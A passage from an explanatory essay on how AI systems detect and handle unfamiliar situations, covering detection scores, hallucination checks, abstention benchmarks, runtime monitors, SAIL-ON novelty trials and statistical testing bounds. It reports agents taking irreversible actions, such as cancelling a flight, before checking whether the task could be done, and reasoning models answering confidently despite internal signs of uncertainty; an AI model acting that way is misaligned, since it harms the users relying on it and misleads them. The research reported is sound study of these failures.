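An engineer turns any of these scores into a detector by choosing a threshold beyond which the system raises an alarm. A stricter threshold catches more outside cases but causes more false alarms. AUROC, the area under a curve that plots this trade-off, summarises all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outside case gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

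Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the highest softmax probability in this way. They gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91% even though the noise contained no digit. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually got an even higher probability. A score can therefore rank inputs well even when it is useless as a probability.

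The ranking was poor when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. For a program trained on newspaper text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

Another common measure fixes one error rate and reports the other. An engineer might set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar cases, then count how many familiar cases it also flags. Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, and report the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts. The table gives averages over six collections of unfamiliar pictures.

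| Score | Outside pictures let through | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% |
| Energy, after training on extra unfamiliar pictures | 3.3% | 98.9% |

The energy score accepted about a third fewer outside pictures than the softmax score, although the AUROC hardly changed. Softmax had the higher AUROC for pictures of textures and house numbers. The large improvement in the last row came from extra training pictures outside the classifier's categories, and it may be smaller for pictures that resemble neither these nor the familiar ones. The networks and pictures were small, so the figures are better evidence about how the scores differ than about what a current system would miss.

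### Rare events and false alarms

When unfamiliar cases are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one case in 1,000 is one the system was not designed for, and a detector catches 95% of these cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms over the 99,900 familiar cases. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are right, and a person who has to check them all will probably soon stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

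AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares one outside case with one familiar case, as if both were equally common. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one kind is much rarer than the other, and they also report a measure that accounts for how common each kind is.

The same detector's alarms are far more reliable on the day of a storm. If one picture in five shows a flooded street, 83% of the alarms are right. The share of pictures that trigger an alarm rises from about 5% on an ordinary day to 23%. Someone monitoring a fleet could therefore notice the storm from the number of alarms, even though a single alarm is weak evidence on an ordinary day. The pictures would have to come from many places, since one camera facing an odd-looking street could produce hundreds of false alarms.

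### Limits of detection

Engineers can train a generative model instead of using a classifier's outputs. The model learns the distribution of the inputs and assigns a probability density to any new picture. A low density should mean that the picture is unfamiliar.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that models can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind they were trained on. One model, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, averaged 3.46 bits per colour value on new photographs of the same kind and 2.39 on images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Two other types of model trained on the photographs also assigned a higher density to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to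 the photographs.

For example, suppose a picture has 3,072 colour values, and each varies independently around medium grey according to a normal distribution. The picture with the highest density is plain grey, because every value is at its most likely level. But a typical picture from this distribution is about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations away from plain grey, and pictures close to plain grey practically never occur. A picture can therefore have high density without resembling the training examples. Nalisnick and colleagues similarly explain the result for a restricted version of one of their models by the averages and spread of the data and the shape of the model's density function.

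Their result applies to density as a detector, so another method might still tell the two kinds of picture apart. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the energy score rejected 64% of house numbers, though it was not a reliable detector either.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examine whether any training method could be reliable in general. If a share α of cases is outside, they define the risk of a detector h as

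R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is its average loss on familiar cases and R_out its average loss on outside ones. The training method receives only familiar examples. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the method's expected risk approaches the lowest that its family of detectors can reach. This must hold for every combination of familiar and outside cases under consideration.

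Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if familiar and outside cases can overlap in some of the combinations. For example, the same picture of brown water could come from a harmless puddle, which is familiar, or a deep flood, which is not. Whether the system should raise an alarm depends on how common floods will be, which it cannot learn from recordings of puddles.

Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and outside inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of detectors that have limited complexity, can flag any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that removing the limit on complexity is not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many ways of dividing familiar inputs from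 outside ones. For example, recordings of puddles 3 and 4 centimetres deep do not establish whether a depth of 3.5 centimetres is familiar.

Detection becomes learnable if every outside case is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector based on nearest-neighbour distance, which accepts only inputs within τ of a training example, will then never accept an outside case, and its false alarms will become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. Filling that region may take an impractical number of examples, however. Dividing each feature's range into ten steps gives 1,000 combinations for three features and 10²⁰ for twenty, although real inputs usually occupy only a small part of that space.

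These theorems rule out a detector that works against every possible surprise, and Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different methods. The theorems do not show that detectors fail on typical surprises. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work in tests because the test data are well separated. Measuring the distance between inputs does not help when a rule changes but the inputs stay the same, as in the altered poker game.

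### Disagreement between a language model's answers

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a spread of probability over different words need not mean that it is uncertain about the facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure disagreement between meanings. Their program samples ten answers to the same question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, a simple version of semantic entropy is

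H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example with four answers to a question about the capital of Canada: "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The first and last mean the same, so the three meanings have shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Treating every wording as different would give 2 bits. If the model had answered "Toronto" all four times, the entropy would be 0, even though the capital is Ottawa.

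The method can detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it distinguished right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. It can also raise false alarms. In one case, some answers gave a television service's full launch date and others only the year, and the program counted these as different meanings.

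Farquhar and colleagues also tested a detector that, unlike semantic entropy, has to be trained on examples of right and wrong answers. It did worse when those examples came from a different set of questions than the test, so a trained detector can itself be less reliable on inputs outside its training distribution.

Semantic entropy does not help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. The models in the experiment date from 2023, but newer work has not removed this limit. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the probabilities of individual words and reports that consistently confident errors are still hard to identify. Word probabilities alone are informative, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86 in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026).

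### Whether models decline to answer

A user may benefit more if the model declines to answer, which researchers call abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as stated. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose per kilogram is given but the dog's weight is not. A response counted as abstaining if it pointed out what was missing or expressed uncertainty.

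Larger models abstained barely more often than smaller ones. Models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without it, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate when it is not. This resembles the gap that Singh and colleagues found between recognising a changed environment and revising the method. Training that rewards only correct final answers may be one cause, since it can reward a guess but never an abstention.

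Those were models from 2024 and early 2025. Some newer models abstain often, but not necessarily on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong option in its place. When the correct answer was present, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions, the Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%, and the Gemini models on about 6%. Removing the correct answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and Astra had the largest increase, at 11.1 points. If half the questions had lacked a correct option, only about 54% of Astra's abstentions would have been on that half.

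This comparison is somewhat unfair to cautious models, because a model that can't work out the answer should abstain even when the answer is among the options. But the small increases show that the models seldom detected that the correct option was missing, so a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model recognises unanswerable questions.

An agent that should not carry out a task has to abstain in time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated computer environments. The tasks in a pair are almost identical, but the agent should carry out one and abstain from the other because of a problem such as a missing detail, a failing tool or conflicting records. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that acts at random with probability q scores q(1 − q)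 on average, or at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents declined only after taking a harmful action. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, then reported the problem. How well models performed ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to how well they abstained. The models included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 but not their successors, and each model attempted each task only once.

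### Comparing expected with observed outcomes

Agents and robots can also test their assumptions by predicting the result of each action and checking what happens. The robot agent in *EMPIRIC* (2026) writes down the expected outcome of every step in its plan. For example, if it assumes that two blocks are glued together, it predicts that lifting one will raise the other. If the blocks come apart, the check fails, the sequence stops, and the agent can change the plan, gather more information or edit its model of the world. The robot may not observe the blocks perfectly, so the check fails if the expected outcome is more likely false than true.

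Such a check covers only outcomes that the agent thought to write down, and hand-written preconditions have the same limit. But the agent can write new checks for each plan, so nobody has to foresee the situation years earlier. Checking only what the plan needs also avoids some alarms about harmless changes. In the CartPole test with altered gravity, for example, a check on the pole's angle would correctly have raised no alarm.

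Other monitors compare the whole observed scene with a prediction from a learned world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one, Check-VLA, that uses a separately trained model whose parameters stay fixed during use, so the standard of comparison stays stable. However, in a scene unlike its training data, the world model itself may be wrong, and it is impossible to tell from the mismatch alone whether the robot or the monitor has failed.

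Some monitors work without predicting the scene. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), works partly by checking whether the robot's planned actions are consistent from one moment to the next. Like semantic entropy, this test misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, so Sentinel also has a detector for other failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that uses two neural networks to recognise unfamiliar observations. One network stays fixed, and engineers train the other to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar observations, and a large enough difference triggers an alarm.

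A check on results comes too late if the action is irreversible, as with the cancelled flight. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026) makes this objection to monitors that detect violations only after they occur. An agent can reduce the problem by checking first, for example by searching for a free seat before cancelling. To do this, it must recognise that something might be wrong, and models that plan for robots often miss even visible problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested such models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions, including some that referred to an object absent from the scene. The models declined between 9.2% and 39.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 models declined less often at higher reasoning settings.

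### When to hand over

After an alarm, a system can continue, or it can hand over to a person or a fallback. Let p be the probability that its own decision is right, C the cost of an error and H the cost of handing over. The system should hand over when

(1 − p) × C > H, or equivalently p < 1 − H/C.

If an error causes a loss of 100 units and handing over to a person causes a loss of 2, the system should continue only when its confidence exceeds 98%, assuming the person makes no mistakes. If the person is wrong 1% of the time, the expected loss from handing over rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 97%.

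*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes applying the same reasoning to tests of language models. The instructions would state a confidence target t, and each wrong answer would incur a penalty of t/(1 − t) points. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. The penalty would be 9 points for a target of 90% and 49 points for the 98% in the example.

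A model may not follow a confidence target stated in its prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to request advice when their confidence fell below a given level. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until that level reached 80%, and the researchers had to reword the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to adjust their decisions to the stated target, and notes that an earlier attempt failed to make behaviour vary with the target.

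The rule also requires calibrated confidence, meaning that the system is right in 99% of the cases where it reports 99%. If it reports 99% on flooded streets but is right only 90% of the time, it continues with an average loss of 10, when handing over would have meant a loss of 2. Too little confidence is also wasteful. A system that reports 95% when it is right 99.5% of the time hands over with a loss of 2, when continuing would have meant an average loss of 0.5. Engineers can correct such errors with labelled cases, but they usually have few or none from situations the system was not designed for.

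An unfamiliarity alarm can partly make up for this if engineers know roughly how often it is right. Suppose the robot's decisions are right 99% of the time on familiar streets and 50% of the time on flooded ones. On an ordinary day, when only 1.9% of alarms are right, a decision made after an alarm is right about 98.1% of the time, which is just high enough for the robot to continue. On the day of the storm, when 83% of alarms are right, a decision made after an alarm is right only about 58% of the time, so the robot should hand over.

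A surge in requests for remote assistance, as in the San Francisco power cut, can also raise the penalty for handing over. If it rises from 2 to 20 while the penalty for an error stays at 100, the confidence threshold for acting without help falls from 98% to 80%. A car that is 90% confident should then cross the junction, but one programmed with the old threshold will stay where it is and lengthen the queue.

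## Finding the limits of a system before it is used

An alarm during use may come too late for the first robot that drives into a flood, so engineers also look for a system's limits before anyone relies on it. They usually test it on held-out data. Lohn points out that developers almost always draw this data at random from the same collection as the training data. If one picture in 10,000 shows a flooded street, a held-out set of 1,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing none. A set of 100,000 would contain about ten, too few to show the depth at which the model starts to fail. Held-out data can give an accurate error rate for familiar conditions, but testers need cases on both sides of a limit to locate it. They must create such cases on purpose or estimate how much their tests have missed.

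### Undisclosed changes in SAIL-ON

DARPA ran SAIL-ON, a programme on how AI systems handle surprises, from 2019 to 2023. Its summary of the programme, *SAIL-ON*, says military systems should handle surprises such as an adversary's unexpected actions, fluctuating weather and unfamiliar terrain. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the people who design an agent have often also designed its tests, so they have already thought of every surprise in them. SAIL-ON therefore had ten teams design the agents and six separate teams evaluate them. It also required each agent to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one of them.

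One domain was Monopoly, in which players buy properties, charge rent and can build houses only after acquiring every property of a colour. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe changes their simulator can make to the game. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build there immediately, because no other property has that colour. If Park Place, the other property in its colour group, also turns lime green, hardly anything changes. If a third die is added, a player on Park Place can no longer reach Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll.

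In the evaluations described here, a trial consisted of 100 games. The first few followed the ordinary rules. The evaluators then made one change without announcing it and kept it for the remaining games, and the agent could not stop to retrain. A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent reported a change after it had happened and not before. For recovery, the evaluators compared the agent's win rate W with that of a baseline program that could not adapt:

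reaction score = W(agent, after the change) / W(baseline, before the change).

In the programme's final phase, agents also had to characterise the change by placing it in an agreed hierarchy of novelties.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* that their Monopoly agent won 76.5% of its games under the ordinary rules. The evaluators graded changes to the game as easy, medium or hard.

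| Kind of change | Detected: easy | Medium | Hard | Games won afterwards: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 40% | 47% | 48% | 71% | 65% | 29% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90% | 90% | 75% | 70% | 94% | 62% |
| Changed positions or colour groups | 52% | 32% | 32% | 75% | 78% | 82% |

The agent detected only a third of the hard changes to positions and colours, yet it won more games after them than under the ordinary rules. It detected hard new classes more often but did far worse after them. A single combined score would have hidden this mismatch. Holder and colleagues similarly report that, across the whole programme, good play after a change did not depend directly on detecting it, and characterising the change did not significantly help agents adapt.

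*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later evaluation in which a team with some of the same members did much better at detection. Their agent predicted how the board should look after each move and compared this with what it observed. For example, if a player with $500 pays a jail fine of $50, the agent expects $450 to remain. If the player has $477 instead, the fine must now be $23. The evaluators tested the agent on more than 60 changes in at least 600 trials. It raised no false alarms and detected the change in every trial, except for hard changes to the relations between properties, where it detected 80%.

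The agent missed some of those rules because it never triggered them. One applied only to a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive, so the agent might go through a whole trial without owning them all. Missing the rule did no harm in that case, but the agent would have been unprepared if it had bought them later.

The agent's reaction scores were all above 100%, partly because it was already stronger than the baseline. On hard changes to the interactions between players, its score fell from 122% to 113%. Since the baseline won 65% of its games, the agent's win rate fell from about 79% to 74%. In the team's internal tests, the agent won 82% to 90% of its games with its methods for handling novelty switched on, and still won 68% to 76% with them off. Much of its success after a change therefore came from playing well in general.

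Hiding the changes from developers makes a good result more informative. If they knew that the jail fine would change, they could add a line of code for it, and the test would then measure their preparation. In SAIL-ON, developers had to write methods that could cope with changes they had not foreseen. The evaluators did not know how Thai and colleagues' agent worked, so they could not choose changes to suit it.

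The secrecy was incomplete, since the developers knew that the game would be Monopoly and that each trial would contain one lasting change. Kejriwal and Thomas also acknowledge that the tests relied on good faith, because an agent could have looked for clues in the simulator's syntax. Holder and colleagues consider hidden tests essential, but note that they make it difficult for other researchers to verify the results.

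### Searching for failures in simulation

The SAIL-ON evaluators used a library of changes, about 45 to 50 of them at one stage. A program can try far more situations if it has a simulator and a definition of failure. It can draw the details of each scenario at random, which is called random testing, or run a guided search, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario.

The imaginary delivery robot crosses a simulated road as a cyclist approaches. Five settings can each take ten values: the cyclist's speed, the cyclist's starting distance, the position of a parked van, the glare of the sun and the wetness of the road. This gives 100,000 scenarios, and the robot hits the cyclist in exactly one. Random testing takes 100,000 runs on average to find it.

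A guided search can measure the smallest gap between robot and cyclist in each run. It tries all ten values of the first setting, keeps the one with the smallest gap, and moves on to the next setting. If each setting affects the gap independently of the others, the search finds the collision within 50 runs. But if the gap stays at two metres until all five settings are right, measuring it doesn't help the search, which may do no better than chance. If all 100,000 scenarios are equally likely, the failure rate is 0.001%, not the 2% implied by one collision in 50 runs, because the search didn't choose those runs at random.

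A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. To reproduce the Cruise dragging, a scenario would have needed another car to throw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane, and a simulated lidar that lost most of her body at close range. Testers would also have had to keep the run going after the first collision to see the car pull over with her underneath. The wrong label on the map is even harder to reproduce, because if a simulator builds its streets from the car's own map, the map always matches them.

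The simulator can also produce failures that could not happen on a street. A simulated cyclist may ride through the van, or the water may reflect laser light like a wall. A guided search is especially likely to find such failures, because it selects for whatever makes the robot fail, including faults in the simulator. Testers can restrict the settings to possible values, repeat the run in a different simulator, or re-enact some of the failures on a closed track with a dummy. If they re-enact 20 randomly chosen failures out of 400 and five recur on the track, about a quarter of the 400 may be real, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 49%.

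Testers should also check that the robot could have avoided the failure, much as AGNI keeps a changed task only if an adapted solution succeeds. Testers learn little about a moving robot's software from a collision with a cyclist who appears half a metre in front of it.

False failures waste engineers' time, but undetected failures are more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. Testing many scenarios provides little reassurance if most of them differ only in the colour of the parked cars. Plots like those used in expressive range analysis can show whether the scenarios cluster in the properties that testers measure.

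### What a run without failures proves

Testers can also draw cases at random from normal operation and count the failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A system that completes 3,000 trials without a failure therefore has a failure rate of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed as 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need about 4,700 trials to reach 0.1%.

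Many published tests are too small to show that failures are very rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from language models. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on a collection of 313. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. The largest collection, with 2,100 prompts, can lower that bound only to 0.14%. Seven of the eight are large enough to establish a bound of 1%.

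The trials must also be independent. At ten frames per second, 3,000 camera frames cover five minutes on one street, and if the street is dry, every frame shows a dry street. For object detection by lidar, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) therefore counts a frame or a whole recorded sequence as one unit only if the test can treat it as an independent draw. It also requires at least about 3/α units for each condition, where α is the permitted error rate. With a limit of 0.1%, twenty combinations of weather and road type would need 60,000 units without errors. Showing that a system misses the limit can take far fewer units if many of them contain errors.

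In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher rate, a company would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. Waymo's cars had covered almost that distance by June 2026, but they did so in service, after the company had decided to release them, and it changed their software along the way. Strictly, the count starts again with each new version, unless engineers can show that the update could not have made the cars more dangerous.

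Stricter standards are even harder to verify by testing. Lohn puts aviation's most demanding level at about one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single machine.

Engineers can try to reach such levels by combining less reliable parts. Suppose the delivery robot's camera misses 1% of obstacles and its bumper sensor misses 5%. If the two fail independently, both miss the same obstacle in 0.05% of cases. Establishing that rate by testing them together would take 6,000 trials without a failure, whereas establishing the separate rates would take about 300 for the camera and 60 for the bumper. But *R-BED* warns against assuming independence without evidence. Muddy water might disable both sensors at once, and the rate at which both fail could be anything from 0 to the smaller of the two rates,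 here 1%.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

A system may have passed every test and still be about to meet a kind of situation that no test included. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability of this from the number of types that testers have seen exactly once. If 200 types of situation each occurred exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is about

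200 / 10,000 = 2%.

Of the 10,000 encounters, 200 were each the only one of their type. These are the encounters that would have been new if they had come last. If the order is random, the last encounter had a 2% chance of being one of them, and the next encounter has roughly the same chance of being new.

The result depends on how testers define a type. Ten floods count as one familiar type if the testers record them all as "flooded street", but as ten types seen once each if they also record the depth and the light. Unseen types may remain even when the estimate is zero, because a type that makes up one encounter in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among 10,000 encounters. The robot may also handle a new type of situation without failing.

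*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing, based on the total probability of failures not yet seen. The method calculates an upper bound on this probability, updates it as testing continues, and lets testers stop once it falls below a threshold they set in advance. An ordinary 95% bound is unsuitable because testers who check it after every trial get many chances to stop on a lucky result. The proposed bounds have a chosen probability of all holding throughout testing. No fixed number of tests could give the same guarantee for every system, because failures can be spread over so many rare types that almost all of them remain unseen.

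The 3/n bound and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that encounters are independent and that conditions in use have the same distribution as in testing. If the robot fails only on flooded streets, and one street in 10,000 is flooded, it has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 trials. The testers' bound of 0.1% is correct for ordinary weather, but when a storm floods 20% of the streets, the failure rate is 200 times the bound. An estimate that 2% of encounters are of unseen types can be equally wrong if the testers made it in summer and the robot then meets snow.

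*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each class of conditions will occur and re-weighting the test results to match. Testers can then include many more floods than the robot would normally meet, and weight each class's failure rate by how often that class is expected to occur, as with the foxes and deer. This handles a change in known frequencies, but only if somebody has listed flooding as a class and tested it.

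### How novelty tests age

The situations in a test become more familiar to a system once its developers know the test. The most direct cause is contamination, when test cases or close copies of them get into the training data. Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it. If they try 100 versions of an agent on the same 100 tasks, and every version can solve half of all such tasks, the best version will score about 62% or 63% by luck, and about 50% on new tasks. Similarly, if engineers fix each failure and repeat the same 3,000 cases until none fails, they can no longer use the 3/n bound, because they have fitted the system to those cases.

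SAIL-ON's evaluators occasionally released small sets of changes they had already used, to help the teams improve, and based the next evaluation on changes they had kept secret. The teams could still learn what kinds of change to expect. Detection rates in Monopoly ranged from 32% to 90% in the evaluation that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reported and from 80% to 100% in the later one. The kinds of change also differed between the two evaluations, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better methods and how much from familiarity with the test.

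ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent case. Its official games are private, but anyone could learn the coloured grid, the controls and the style of puzzle from the 25 public ones. Some of the steep rise in scores between March and September 2026 may therefore come from training on similar games, and a high score is now weaker evidence of how well a system handles unfamiliar rules in general than it would have been in March.

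Researchers could measure this ageing by writing new games with hidden rules in a different format, perhaps without a grid, and testing the same models on the old and new games. A large drop in scores on the new games would suggest that familiarity with the old format had raised the earlier scores, unless the new games were harder. Holder and colleagues found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty beforehand, so the researchers would need people to play both sets to compare their difficulty. *NovPhy* already compared people with programs on physics puzzles with undisclosed changes, and the people did better.
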